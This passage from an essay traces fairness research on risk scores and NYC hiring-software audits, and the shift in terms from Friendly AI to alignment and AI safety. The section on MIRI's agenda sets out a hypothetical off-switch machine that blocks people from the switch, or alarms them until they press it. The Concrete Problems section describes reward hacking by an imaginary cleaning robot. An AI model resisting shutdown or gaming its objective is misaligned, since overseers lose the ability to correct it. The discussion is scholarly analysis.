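A more basic problem is that every figure in the table uses arrests to measure reoffending. If the police arrest Black residents more readily than white residents for the same conduct, some white people counted as "non-reoffenders" did reoffend but weren't arrested, and no one can detect this by rearranging the counts.

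### Why the measures conflict

Mathematicians soon showed that the dispute would have arisen with almost any tool. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend. Let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of flagged people who reoffend, FNR (false negative rate) the share of reoffenders the tool misses, and FPR (false positive rate) the share of non-reoffenders it flags. Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) gives the relation between them:

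FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting. For example, a tool might have the same PPV (0.6) and FNR (0.35) in two groups of 1,000 people, where 50% of the first group and 40% of the second reoffend.

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders flagged (65%) | 325 | 260 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 217 | 173 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 600 |
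| FPR | 43% | 29% |

The third row follows from the PPV. If 60% of flagged people reoffend, there are two false alarms for every three correct flags. The first group has more reoffenders, so it has more correct flags and more false alarms. Those false alarms are also spread over fewer non-reoffenders. A non-reoffender in the first group has a 43% chance of being flagged, compared with 29% in the second, although nothing in the tool refers to groups.

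Equalising the false positive rates means giving up something else. The tool could flag fewer people in the first group until its FPR also fell to 29%, but if PPV stayed at 0.6, it would miss 57% of that group's reoffenders instead of 35%. Or it could keep missing 35% and become more accurate for the first group only. A flag would then mean a 69% chance of reoffending in the first group and a 60% chance in the second, so Northpointe's defence would no longer hold. In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended by ProPublica's count, close to the rates in this example.

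*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues, proves a similar result for scores on a scale, which need no cut-off. The first condition, calibration, requires that in each group, about 30% of people with a score of 30% reoffend. The other two require that reoffenders have the same average score in each group, and that non-reoffenders do too. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups reoffend at equal rates.

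The theorems do not establish which condition to drop. *Fairness in machine learning* argues against treating equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. This argument has some merit, because a group's false positive rate depends on how many of its members score just above the cut-off, and a tool can produce unequal rates while giving identical people identical scores. Chouldechova examines the consequences of errors, using a hypothetical system in which sentences depend on risk scores. If a flag means more time in jail, innocent members of the group with the higher false positive rate will serve more of it. I do not expect a mathematical argument to settle this, since the disagreement is over who should bear the harm from a tool's mistakes.

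### Money for fairness research

Researchers could then apply for funding to study the conflict between measures. In 2019 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of US university research, and Amazon launched a programme on "Fairness in Artificial Intelligence". Each intended to contribute about $10 million over three years, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). The first call for proposals, NSF (2019), offered $7.6 million for six to nine projects.

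The NSF call's topics included explainability, accountability, and biases in data and algorithms. It gave examples of useful technical work, including statistical methods for spotting bias in a running system and proofs that "certain fairness criteria are mutually inconsistent", like those Kleinberg and Chouldechova had published. It also cited a 2018 workshop where researchers had drawn up a theoretical agenda for fairness in machine learning. This is fairly direct evidence that NSF adopted a category made by researchers as a funding topic. But NSF might have spent as much on these researchers without it, since they might have applied to its other computer science programmes under another heading.

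The call's conditions narrowed the subject further. Every lead researcher had to have expertise in computer science, and every project had to show "computational innovation". The call also stated that funded projects would enable "broadened acceptance of AI systems". Even a good study of whether a county should stop using risk scores would have been an awkward fit.

A later version of the NSF programme page broadened the description somewhat, adding sociology and economics to the relevant disciplines and participatory design to the topics. The final call, NSF (2021), set budgets of $600,000 to $1 million per project, down from $750,000 to $1.25 million at the start. In 2022 NSF announced 13 awards worth up to $9.5 million. Two of the titles, "Breaking the Tradeoff Barrier in Algorithmic Fairness" and "Fair Representation Learning: Fundamental Trade-Offs and Algorithms", refer to the conflict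 between measures. Others concern speech recognition, graduate admissions, the care of critically ill patients and the use of risk scores in juvenile courts. The programme ended before US officials began removing words such as "bias" and "fairness" from official remits.

Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, objected to Amazon's part in it. He argued in *Nature* in 2019 that companies should not keep "the power they have gained to frame research" on their own systems (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Don't let industry write the rules for AI*, 2019). He wanted public funding, and he wanted companies to provide data that independent researchers could use.

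NSF answered in AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019) that Amazon would not choose the winners and that results would be open. Under the call, Amazon could not see the proposals or watch the reviews, and its staff could advise a project only with the researchers' consent. These safeguards are real, but they address favouritism, which was not Benkler's main worry. A sponsor that has helped to define a programme can influence what people propose without picking the winners. However, nobody has shown that Amazon removed a topic that NSF would have included on its own.

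The Intercept's essay describes the promotion of "ethical AI" as a lobbying strategy. It argues that technology firms can accept voluntary principles, or laws that require technical adjustments, but not bans. It points out that Microsoft backed a law requiring tests for bias in facial recognition while several cities were banning some uses of the technology. Within about a year, Facebook, Google and IBM had all published fairness tools or principles. The fairness conference's sponsors included Google, Facebook, Microsoft and a $27 million fund run from MIT and Harvard.

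The essay makes a good case that fairness suited these firms. Its claim that they "conjured up" the field is less convincing, because the early evidence on risk scores came from a charity worker and a newsroom. The writer was also a party to some of the disputes the essay describes.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York was the first city to require measurements of this kind from private employers. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023, covers automated employment decision tools, meaning software that scores or sorts candidates and substantially assists or replaces a human decision. According to *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), a presentation by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, an employer's two main duties are to get a "bias audit" of the tool within the year before using it and to notify candidates.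 The employer must also post a summary of the audit online. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

Each audit centers on the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 200 white and 150 Black people apply for a job, and the software advances 60 of the white applicants and 33 of the Black applicants. The selection rates are 30% and 22%, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.22/0.30, or about 0.73, which is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. For software that gives scores, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of the group scoring above the median.

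The employer in this example can keep using the tool, because the law requires only that the ratio be published and sets no minimum. Other discrimination laws still apply, which gives an employer a reason to avoid producing the figure.

The impact ratio is statistical parity written as a fraction, so it has the weakness that Dwork and her colleagues described. A tool could advance the right number of Black applicants while rejecting the best of them. Error rates like those for COMPAS would be more informative, but calculating them would require knowing how rejected applicants would have done in the job. The median is a questionable choice too. If a company interviews only the top 5%, two groups can do equally well at the median and very differently at the cutoff.

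Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time had published 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

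The other employers may not have broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software plays a large enough part in hiring to be covered. Two companies could use the same product and only one would owe an audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance," meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether one was due. Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Most employers in the sample had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample probably doesn't represent warehouses or fast-food chains well.

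Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and assembled 116 audits from 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine ratios below 0.8 out of 386. The results differ mostly because Gerchick's team counted audits, while Wright's counted individual ratios. An audit contains many ratios, and one below 0.8 is enough to put it in the 53%.

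Some of the numbers mean very little. The rules allow auditors to use "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and one audit used scores from a random number generator. A more common problem is that many applicants do not state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits left some people out for this reason. Suppose a company knows of 100 Black applicants, 40 of whom advanced, and has 50 more of unknown race. If all 50 were Black, the true selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 27% to 60%, depending on how many of the 50 advanced. Using this extreme assumption for each group in turn, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

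The law also requires audits to cover race and sex but not age, disability or pregnancy. Gerchick and colleagues cite research attributing this partly to industry lobbying. In 2023 federal officials settled their first case about biased hiring software, which involved a system that rejected older applicants. New York's law would not have required an audit of that system to check for age bias.

City officials were also finding few violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit that called the department's enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem. The comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department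 had trouble spotting violations when an employer had not disclosed its use of AI, as the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), explains. It also relied on complaints, which job seekers can hardly make about software they do not know exists. It received two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article by an IT company.

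Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has since accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. They work for a firm that sells bias audits and would gain business from stricter enforcement.

The law has had some effect without enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had stopped using hiring software because of the law, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it had done so for its New York jobs. Whether this reduced discrimination is unknown, since human recruiters discriminate too and no one has to publish their impact ratios.

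### What the measurements leave out

The best-known theoretical objection to this approach is *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, which Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and three colleagues presented at the fairness conference in 2019. Abstraction, a standard habit in computer science, means treating a component as something that turns inputs into outputs and ignoring the rest. Selbst and his co-authors argue that fairness researchers do this to social decisions. They look for a fair way to get from a defendant's record to a score, and leave out everything around the score.

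Measuring only the COMPAS software leaves out the judge, among other things. Suppose judges follow high scores for Black defendants but often overrule them for white ones. The software's error rates would not change, though the court would have become less fair. Selbst and his co-authors also warn that a tool designed for one setting may not suit another, that installing a tool changes how people around it behave, and that the best remedy may involve no software. They doubt that a formula can capture fairness, because people disagree about what fairness requires and the answer depends on procedure and context.

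A similar dispute occurred in California in 2018. A bill to end cash bail would have expanded the use of risk scores in deciding whom to hold before trial. The Partnership on AI, a group founded by large technology companies, drafted a statement on minimum requirements for using such tools. According to The Intercept, researchers at the MIT Media Lab opposed the tools altogether and complained that the draft made the problem look technical and fixable with better data. A coalition of groups against jail expansion also argued that no risk tool could correct for racial disparities in policing. The final statement added that many experts thought a score alone could never justify detention without an individual hearing. This was a real concession, but the statement was still mainly about how to use the tools well.

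One argument for measurement is that it turned suspicions into claims people could prove. Although Northpointe kept its calculations secret, ProPublica could still show who bore the errors. Anyone could check the dialect studies of content filters by rerunning them. Even critics of technical fixes depend on such tests. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Report 2018* (2018) has a section on the limits of technological "fixes" and "formulas for fairness". Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the institute, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that systems can do harm even when they do not encode bias. Her example was a test by the American Civil Liberties Union in which Amazon's facial recognition software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots.

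I find the reply persuasive for complaints about a particular product, where people can check a number and the company has to respond to it. It doesn't help much in deciding whether to use the product, which is where the objection is strongest. New York's audits are a poor example for either position, because they leave out the setting and often prove nothing about the software.

*Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (Smith, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) suggests how far research has followed the measurable part of the concern. It compares the problem definitions, causes and recommendations in 91 computing papers with those in 28 articles and reports for the general public.

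| | Public sources (28) | Research papers (91) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to social systems, such as jobs or the environment | 21 | 36 |
| Stereotyped or distorted representation | 12 | 62 |
| Recommends regulation | 13 | 5 |
| Recommends reforming how developers build AI | 12 | 78 |

The sources differed most over causes. Of the public sources, 25 blamed systemic bias, such as the policies and customs of institutions. Among the papers, 55 blamed biased training data and 30 gave no cause. Most of the papers recommended something like a better dataset, which is the natural remedy if the dataset is the problem. Researchers asked Black people what they needed from these systems in only four of the papers.

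The paper's text says that no study recommended regulation, but its table lists five that did. The public sources are few, journalists and policy groups wrote many of them, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that these sources do not directly represent the views of Black communities. The literature search covered computing venues but not law or sociology, which would probably say more about institutions, so part of the contrast comes from the choice of venues. The contrast also cannot show whether researchers chose these topics because funders wanted them, because computing journals and conferences publish them, or because a model's output is easier to study than a labour market.

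## How Friendly AI became AI safety and AI alignment

ProPublica could test COMPAS because the software had already scored thousands of people, but there were no comparable records for testing the fear that a machine might one day outwit its makers. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines, and would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Burden and colleagues (2023) call most of the thinking before 2000 extremely speculative in their history of the subject, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. Since then, people who worry about this problem have given it five main names: Friendly AI, the control problem, alignment, AI safety and AI existential safety. Several of the name changes were deliberate attempts to win over outsiders, though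 much of the evidence for the motives comes from participants' memories.

### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build advanced AI safely. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined "Friendly AI" as "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. A spam filter or a risk score makes no such plans, so it falls outside the definition however much harm it does. Yudkowsky judged friendliness by outward behaviour and did not require the AI to feel anything like human affection. He also ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI is unintelligent or misinformed. He thought an AI might quickly improve itself far past the human level, at which point such safeguards would fail.

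By 2014 the institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its staff wanted to replace the term "Friendly AI". They later explained that outside researchers were starting to take the field seriously, and that "friendliness" made the whole problem sound like one of giving a machine kind values. That year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom offered an alternative in his book *Superintelligence*. He wrote of the "control problem", meaning how to control what a superintelligence would do, and compared it to the trouble an employer has with an agent whose interests differ from the employer's. People at MIRI disliked that name too because to them it sounded adversarial, as if the AI already had the wrong goals and someone had to fight it.

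MIRI staff remember Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, suggesting "alignment" in a conversation in 2014. That November, Russell published an essay calling for AI that is provably aligned with human values. He reasoned that a system told to optimise a few variables will often push all the others to extreme values, and that people may care about one of those others. But when asked at a later event, Russell said he had not coined the problem's name. Two researchers had already written about "value alignment" in a little-noticed 2002 paper.

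MIRI's drafts still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and had changed to "aligned AI" by 20 November, according to a staff member who went back to them. That puts the switch close to Russell's essay, which is consistent with the remembered conversation but does not confirm it. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the finished document on 23 December. That document, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals.

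MIRI and Russell soon found that they meant different things. By MIRI's account, Russell meant building machines with good goals that defer to people, while MIRI meant any technical work that leads to good results, including limiting what a system can do. MIRI staff add that "Friendly AI" had always been that broad. That claim fits poorly with the 2001 text, in which Yudkowsky refused to rely on keeping an AI limited. Nate Soares, co-author of the 2014 agenda, skimmed one version of this history and said it did not quite match his memory.

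Yudkowsky used "AI alignment" for all research on making advanced AI produce good outcomes in the real world, but the researcher Paul Christiano uses it for building AI systems that are "trying to do what their operators want them to do". Christiano had been writing about "AI control". In an online exchange headed *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*, he recalls switching to "AI alignment" in 2017 because Rob Bensinger and others at MIRI proposed it as a synonym for Bostrom's control problem.

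The two definitions give different answers when a user asks a model for a convincing scam letter and the model writes one. By Christiano's definition the model may be perfectly aligned with its user, while by Yudkowsky's something has gone wrong. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky's broader definition is terrible because nearly everyone believes their own work leads to good outcomes and so could claim to be doing alignment. MIRI's defenders reply that researchers given a narrow goal may achieve it without achieving the outcome that made it worth pursuing. Both objections are sound. A funder could use Christiano's definition to decide which applications belong in a programme, but it would be little help in judging whether the programme was reducing the danger.

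### What MIRI put on its list

Soares and Fallenstein asked how to build a system that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals, and how to make the system help its programmers correct their mistakes. They drew six research topics from these questions. They looked for topics that were "tractable, uncrowded, and focused", meaning that people could make progress at once, few others were working on them, and the results would help with aligned systems in particular. They considered program verification crucial but left it out, mainly because plenty of researchers already studied it.

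One problem from this line of work concerns a machine with an off switch. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate a result by Soares and others, which Burden and colleagues summarise. Suppose a machine expects to score 50 points for finishing its job.

- If being switched off is worth 10 points to it, it has a reason to stop people from reaching the switch.
- If being switched off is worth 90 points, it has a reason to alarm people until they press the switch.
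- If being switched off is worth exactly 50 points, it has a reason to gamble. A plan with an even chance of scoring 100 or 0 would normally average 50. A machine that can get itself switched off whenever the gamble fails will score 100 or 50, for an average of 75.

Anyone can study this with pen and paper, and no such machine existed in 2014 to experiment on. The same is true of most of the agenda, which deals largely with logic and decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that some people thought it sounded like generic AI theory, but they argued that theory had to come first where mistakes could kill people. Most AI researchers at the time, however, built systems and measured how well they worked, and the agenda gave them little to measure.

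### "Concrete Problems" and the cleaning robot

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who has long worked on extinction risk, remembers the field adopting "AI safety" around 2015. He saw it as an effort to make concern about extinction respectable by broadening it to include problems like preventing self-driving car crashes. Another participant remembers "AI safety" already being in use when "alignment" arrived. Both may be right, since a small group can use a phrase for years before outsiders notice it.

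Krueger's example of the widening is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a paper by six researchers, three at Google Brain and the others at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper equates AI safety with reducing the risk of accidents. It defines an accident as a case where a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for that task produces harmful and unexpected results. This excludes cases where a criminal uses AI to hurt people, because the harm is intended, and cases where a company knowingly profits at other people's expense.

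"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy as separate subjects. Amodei and colleagues strongly support work on them but leave them aside. Leaving out fairness does not follow from their definition of an accident, in which a designer has a task in mind and the system produces a harmful result that nobody expected. A toxicity filter that is trained on biased labels and unexpectedly flags harmless tweets by Black users meets that definition. The line between safety and fairness seems to have followed the division between existing research communities more than the definition.

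Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where in the design process something went wrong and illustrate each type with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

| Problem | What the robot might do | What the designer got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quicker way | The objective covers the task and ignores everything else |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess | A trick satisfies the objective |
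| Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers | Asking people about each item costs too much |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop into an electrical outlet to see what happens | Nothing limits how bad an experiment can be |
| Distributional shift | Use its office habits on a factory floor | The training did not cover the place of use |

The section on side effects shows how hard it is to turn one of these into something a computer can calculate. A designer could penalise the robot for changing its surroundings, with a penalty d(sᵢ, s₀) that grows with the distance between the present state sᵢ and the starting state s₀. But the robot would then try to prevent all change, including changes that people make. The designer could instead compare the present with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is dangerous for a robot that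 is holding a heavy box. The penalty also depends on how the designer describes the world, since a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing. Dwork's definition of fairness also needed a distance that somebody else had to supply.

Another idea was to penalise an agent for its influence. Information theorists use the term "empowerment" for how precisely an agent's actions determine what happens next, and they can measure it. Unfortunately, the measure ignores how much the effects matter. A button that cuts off electricity to a million homes scores only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not, and an agent that does nothing important scores the maximum if someone nearby is writing down its every move.

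Amodei and colleagues said they left out superintelligence because public discussion had concentrated on extreme scenarios, and they thought this focus could lead to needless speculation and a lack of precision. They did not call the scenarios impossible, and they expected the same basic faults to matter more as systems became more capable. Their concern for precision is compatible with Krueger's explanation, which is about respectability, and the text cannot show which mattered more to them.

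"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" said that systems which only make recommendations to people, such as speech software, usually have limited potential to cause harm compared with systems that control things directly. But COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending, also only makes recommendations, and courts can use its scores when deciding whether to jail someone.

Of the five problems, scalable oversight has lasted best, although the name was so new in 2016 that the paper's abstract still has "scalable supervision". The problem then was that people could judge the robot's work, but not often enough. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes scalable oversight as a research field concerned with supervising models that know more than their supervisors, which is close to the scenario that Amodei and colleagues had put aside. In one method, called debate, a model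 answers a question, a second model (often a copy of the first) attacks the answer, and a person decides who won. Researchers can test such methods on tasks where the model does better than the supervisor but worse than an expert. The supervisor tries to get good work out of the model, and the expert then marks the result. Researchers hope that methods which succeed on these tasks will also work where no expert exists.

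Robustness to unfamiliar inputs also became a large field, which now includes inputs that attackers design to fool a model. Reward hacking is still discussed, partly as evidence of other risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that people who expect advanced AI to develop harmful goals cite real cases in which a system exploited a badly specified reward. Side effects and safe exploration seem to have had less influence under their own names. Both are easiest to picture in a robot that learns by acting, whereas the language models that later came to dominate the field learn first from text.

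### The proposal to say "AI accidents"

Around 2017 a writer close to the field went further and suggested replacing "AI risk" with "AI accidents" wherever possible, arguing that "AI risk" makes people think of science fiction and dismiss it. Accidents range from a self-driving car crash to the stock market "flash crash" of 2010 and a court algorithm that turns out to be racist. The most extreme example is Bostrom's imaginary factory AI, which turns the whole planet into paperclips because its designers told it to make as many as possible. People who doubt the paperclip story could still agree that somebody should study accidents. The writer was thinking particularly of officials. In a meeting about AI accidents, nobody would have to risk ridicule by raising the extreme case, because it would already be on the agenda unless somebody removed it.

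Readers objected that the word "accident" would mislead because it suggests a departure from normal working, while the paperclip machine does exactly what it was built to do. One reader recalled that chemists had relabelled their existing work to get nanotechnology funding in the 2000s, and said computer science departments might do the same with AI safety. Another warned that advocates would publicly defend the modest claim about everyday accidents while meaning the extreme one.

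"AI accidents" never became the field's name, but the exchange shows that some people in the field chose words with policymakers and budgets in mind. It doesn't show whether policymakers responded to those words. Including the racist court algorithm also brought fairness back into scope, which the 2016 definition would have allowed all along.

### Testing the list against real failures

Amodei and colleagues illustrated their five problems with an imaginary robot, but by 2018 there were real accidents to study. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) looked for real cases that fit three of the five problems, then asked what each problem's description left out.

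They chose two fatal crashes to illustrate safe exploration because Tesla and Uber were both improving their software with data from cars on public roads. In May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into a truck in Florida after failing to distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The software had not identified her as a pedestrian. News reports focused on these engineering failures. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such crashes for the US government, put more weight on the safeguards around the software.

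The Uber car's human operator was looking at a phone. Other AI researchers already had a term for this, "absent supervision", but it does not quite fit, because Uber's managers had a system for checking on operators afterwards. They rarely used it, and the board blamed an "inadequate safety culture". The Tesla driver could have taken over at any moment, so the car met the requirement that researchers call safe interruptibility. But the driver relied too much on Autopilot, and the car's steering-wheel check for attention did not work well enough. In both cases the safety feature existed, but people did not use it as its designers had assumed.

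Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects is a competition that Netflix ran to improve its film recommendations. Netflix released subscribers' viewing records to the contestants, and subscribers sued over the loss of privacy. Raji and Dobbe argue that side effects are usually described as oversights by a well-meaning designer, but companies sometimes know about a harm and accept it because it falls on other people. They also count harms from building a system, such as low pay for the workers who label disturbing material and the use of millions of people's faces to train facial recognition.

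Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable oversight is a cancer adviser that IBM built with its Watson system for the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. The project cost $62 million over five years. Privacy law barred Watson from using patient records, so it learned from treatment guidelines and published studies. Raji and Dobbe report that its advice was often too general to help, and that it adapted badly to new discoveries. In 2018 a new drug changed lung cancer guidelines based on a trial with 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Four cases would not be enough to change Watson's recommendations. When the project ended, doctors still did not trust the tool enough to use it on real patients. Raji and Dobbe's source for this dates from 2017, so the 2018 drug cannot be the reason the project ended.

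They conclude that safety researchers should study mistakes in building and maintaining systems as well as flaws in theory, derive their categories from real cases, and consult the people a system affects, not only its developers.

A defender of the 2016 list could say that Amodei and colleagues offered research problems for machine learning and never claimed to explain every accident. Their definition does mention implementation errors, and they describe avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding harm to other people's interests. They had also named privacy as a separate subject, so the Netflix case falls outside their stated scope. The crashes fit safe exploration only loosely. A white truck against a bright sky looks more like distributional shift, one of the two problems that Raji and Dobbe did not test. Engineers had also studied overreliance on autopilots for decades, which was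 a reason to leave it off a short list of neglected problems. Raji and Dobbe's three hand-picked problems and four cases cannot show how often the list fails.

These answers hold if the list is read as a research agenda, but they do not help a transport regulator or a hospital that treats it as an account of what makes AI safe. Better object recognition might well have saved both people, so the technical problems were real. But the investigators also found causes that no change to an objective function would fix, and work on those causes would not have seemed to fit the paper's title.

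### "AI existential safety"

For people whose main concern was human extinction, the wider name "AI safety" no longer identified their work, because it could also describe research on making cars brake more reliably. Krueger regards this as dilution. He recalls that when he became a research director at the UK government's AI safety institute, his counterpart Yarin Gal accepted the label "AI safety researcher" but not "AI existential safety researcher".

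The longer phrase had entered the field's vocabulary largely through Krueger and Andrew Critch, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. CHAI announced their report, "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)", on 30 May 2020. ARCHES relates 29 research directions to existential risk, compared with six topics at MIRI and five in "Concrete Problems". It also introduces "prepotence", a property weaker than superintelligence that Critch and Krueger expect to appear earlier and still consider dangerous.

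The blog post *Andrew Critch on Ai Existential Safety* (2021) reproduces Critch's definitions of two terms. AI existential safety means preventing AI from posing risks at least as morally serious as human extinction. AI safety means getting AI systems to avoid risks of any kind, of which existential safety is an extreme special case. Critch and his co-author Krueger had different complaints about the older term, "AI safety". Krueger objected that its meaning had become too wide, whereas Critch thought "safety" was properly a wide word that people concerned with extinction were misusing.

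In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Critch named competition among many AI systems and their owners as the most likely source of existential risk. Such competition could lead to disaster even if no single system had an accident.

### "Alignment" becomes product work

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that predicts the next word of a text but had not learned to follow instructions. Krueger explains in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* how people got around this. A user who wanted the French for "apple" would type a short list of fruits with their translations, leave the last line unfinished, and let GPT-3 continue the pattern. The model could evidently translate, but users had to prompt it cleverly.

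Developers used further training to remove the need for cleverness. They can show a model examples of good answers, then have people compare its outputs and train it towards the ones those people prefer. The second step helps because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, people often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. Researchers worried about extinction had worked on such methods for years. Krueger recalls that the problems they studied went almost overnight from "nonsense" to the centre of AI research, because companies needed the solutions to make a usable product.

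The meaning of "alignment" then shifted. For Krueger it had meant getting an AI to want to do what people want. Many newcomers used it for getting a language model to do what people want, which is broader because a model can also fail by not knowing how. The people using the word also changed. One researcher told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. He also worries that a company can call a model aligned because it seems well behaved, without being able to show that it is.

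Krueger disliked the change he describes, but the commercial motive he gives for it is easy to believe. Christiano disputes that "alignment" ever had a purer meaning for companies to spoil. In the exchange about whether alignment means that AI does not kill everyone, another participant complained that teaching GPT to understand and follow instructions is ordinary capability work. Christiano answered that teaching a model to understand an instruction improves its capability, but training it to follow an instruction it already understands is alignment.

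The early documents give Christiano some support. Soares and Fallenstein limited "aligned" to smarter-than-human systems, but Russell had written in November 2014 that people would need to solve value alignment even for fairly unintelligent machines. By July 2016 MIRI itself was using "aligned" as shorthand for "aligned with the interests of the operators", a definition that fits a customer service chatbot quite well. People outside MIRI could reasonably have thought that their product work qualified as alignment.

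People still mean different things by "alignment." *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* reports informal Twitter polls in which people split about evenly between two meanings: making an AI pursue whatever goal its makers choose, and choosing the right goal. Polls of one writer's followers prove little about the field, but they suggest that a call for proposals on "alignment" would reach people with different projects in mind. The word's history also gives some support to the view that people adopt a label once there is money in the work. It had been available since 2014, but most AI researchers took it up only when the work became valuable to companies.

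### Does AI safety mean all harm from AI?

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to settle what "AI safety" should cover. Under their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Work on bias, privacy, misinformation and the concentration of power would qualify.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the concept people believe they are using from the one that guides their work. Many researchers would probably agree with the Safety Conception if asked. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that, in practice, the field often treats AI safety as work on catastrophes from future systems, or as a branch of safety engineering, and regards research on bias as marginal. This matters because a field's boundaries affect who works together, who counts as an expert and whom governments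 consult.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite "Concrete Problems," by Amodei and colleagues, as an influential work that endorses something like the broad concept of AI safety. The paper defines safety in terms of harm, but only unintended harm from poor design, and it puts fairness, privacy and security in a different class. It therefore supports the broad concept less than they suggest, and is better evidence for the split they want to repair.

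Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue, independently of that reading, that the broad concept shows what different kinds of research have in common. The same sort of test can check whether a language model produces hate speech or instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Researchers who look inside models to see how they reach their answers could use similar methods to find hidden discrimination or deception. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also think that a field that judges every project by how much harm it might prevent will do more good than one that excludes some harms from the start.

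The phrase "on its merits" gives funders no way to compare a modest, well-documented harm to job applicants with a small and disputed chance of extinction. It also allows the relabelling that readers of the "accidents" proposal predicted, since almost any computer scientist can describe a project as reducing some harm from AI. A narrower name avoids both difficulties, but only because choosing it already decides part of what gets funded.

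People on both sides could agree on separate terms without much trouble. Christiano, for example, is content to use "AI safety" for reducing all of AI's bad effects and "AI existential safety" for preventing existential catastrophes, as Critch does. Budgets are harder to divide, since whoever runs a public "AI safety institute" still has to decide whether a study of biased hiring software is part of the institute's job.

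## How funders' calls for proposals turn categories into research

Grant officers often decide whether a study of biased hiring software counts as "AI safety" before anyone applies, because they write the list of topics in the call for proposals. Researchers use the list to decide whether to apply and how to describe their work, and the officers then use it to sort the applications.

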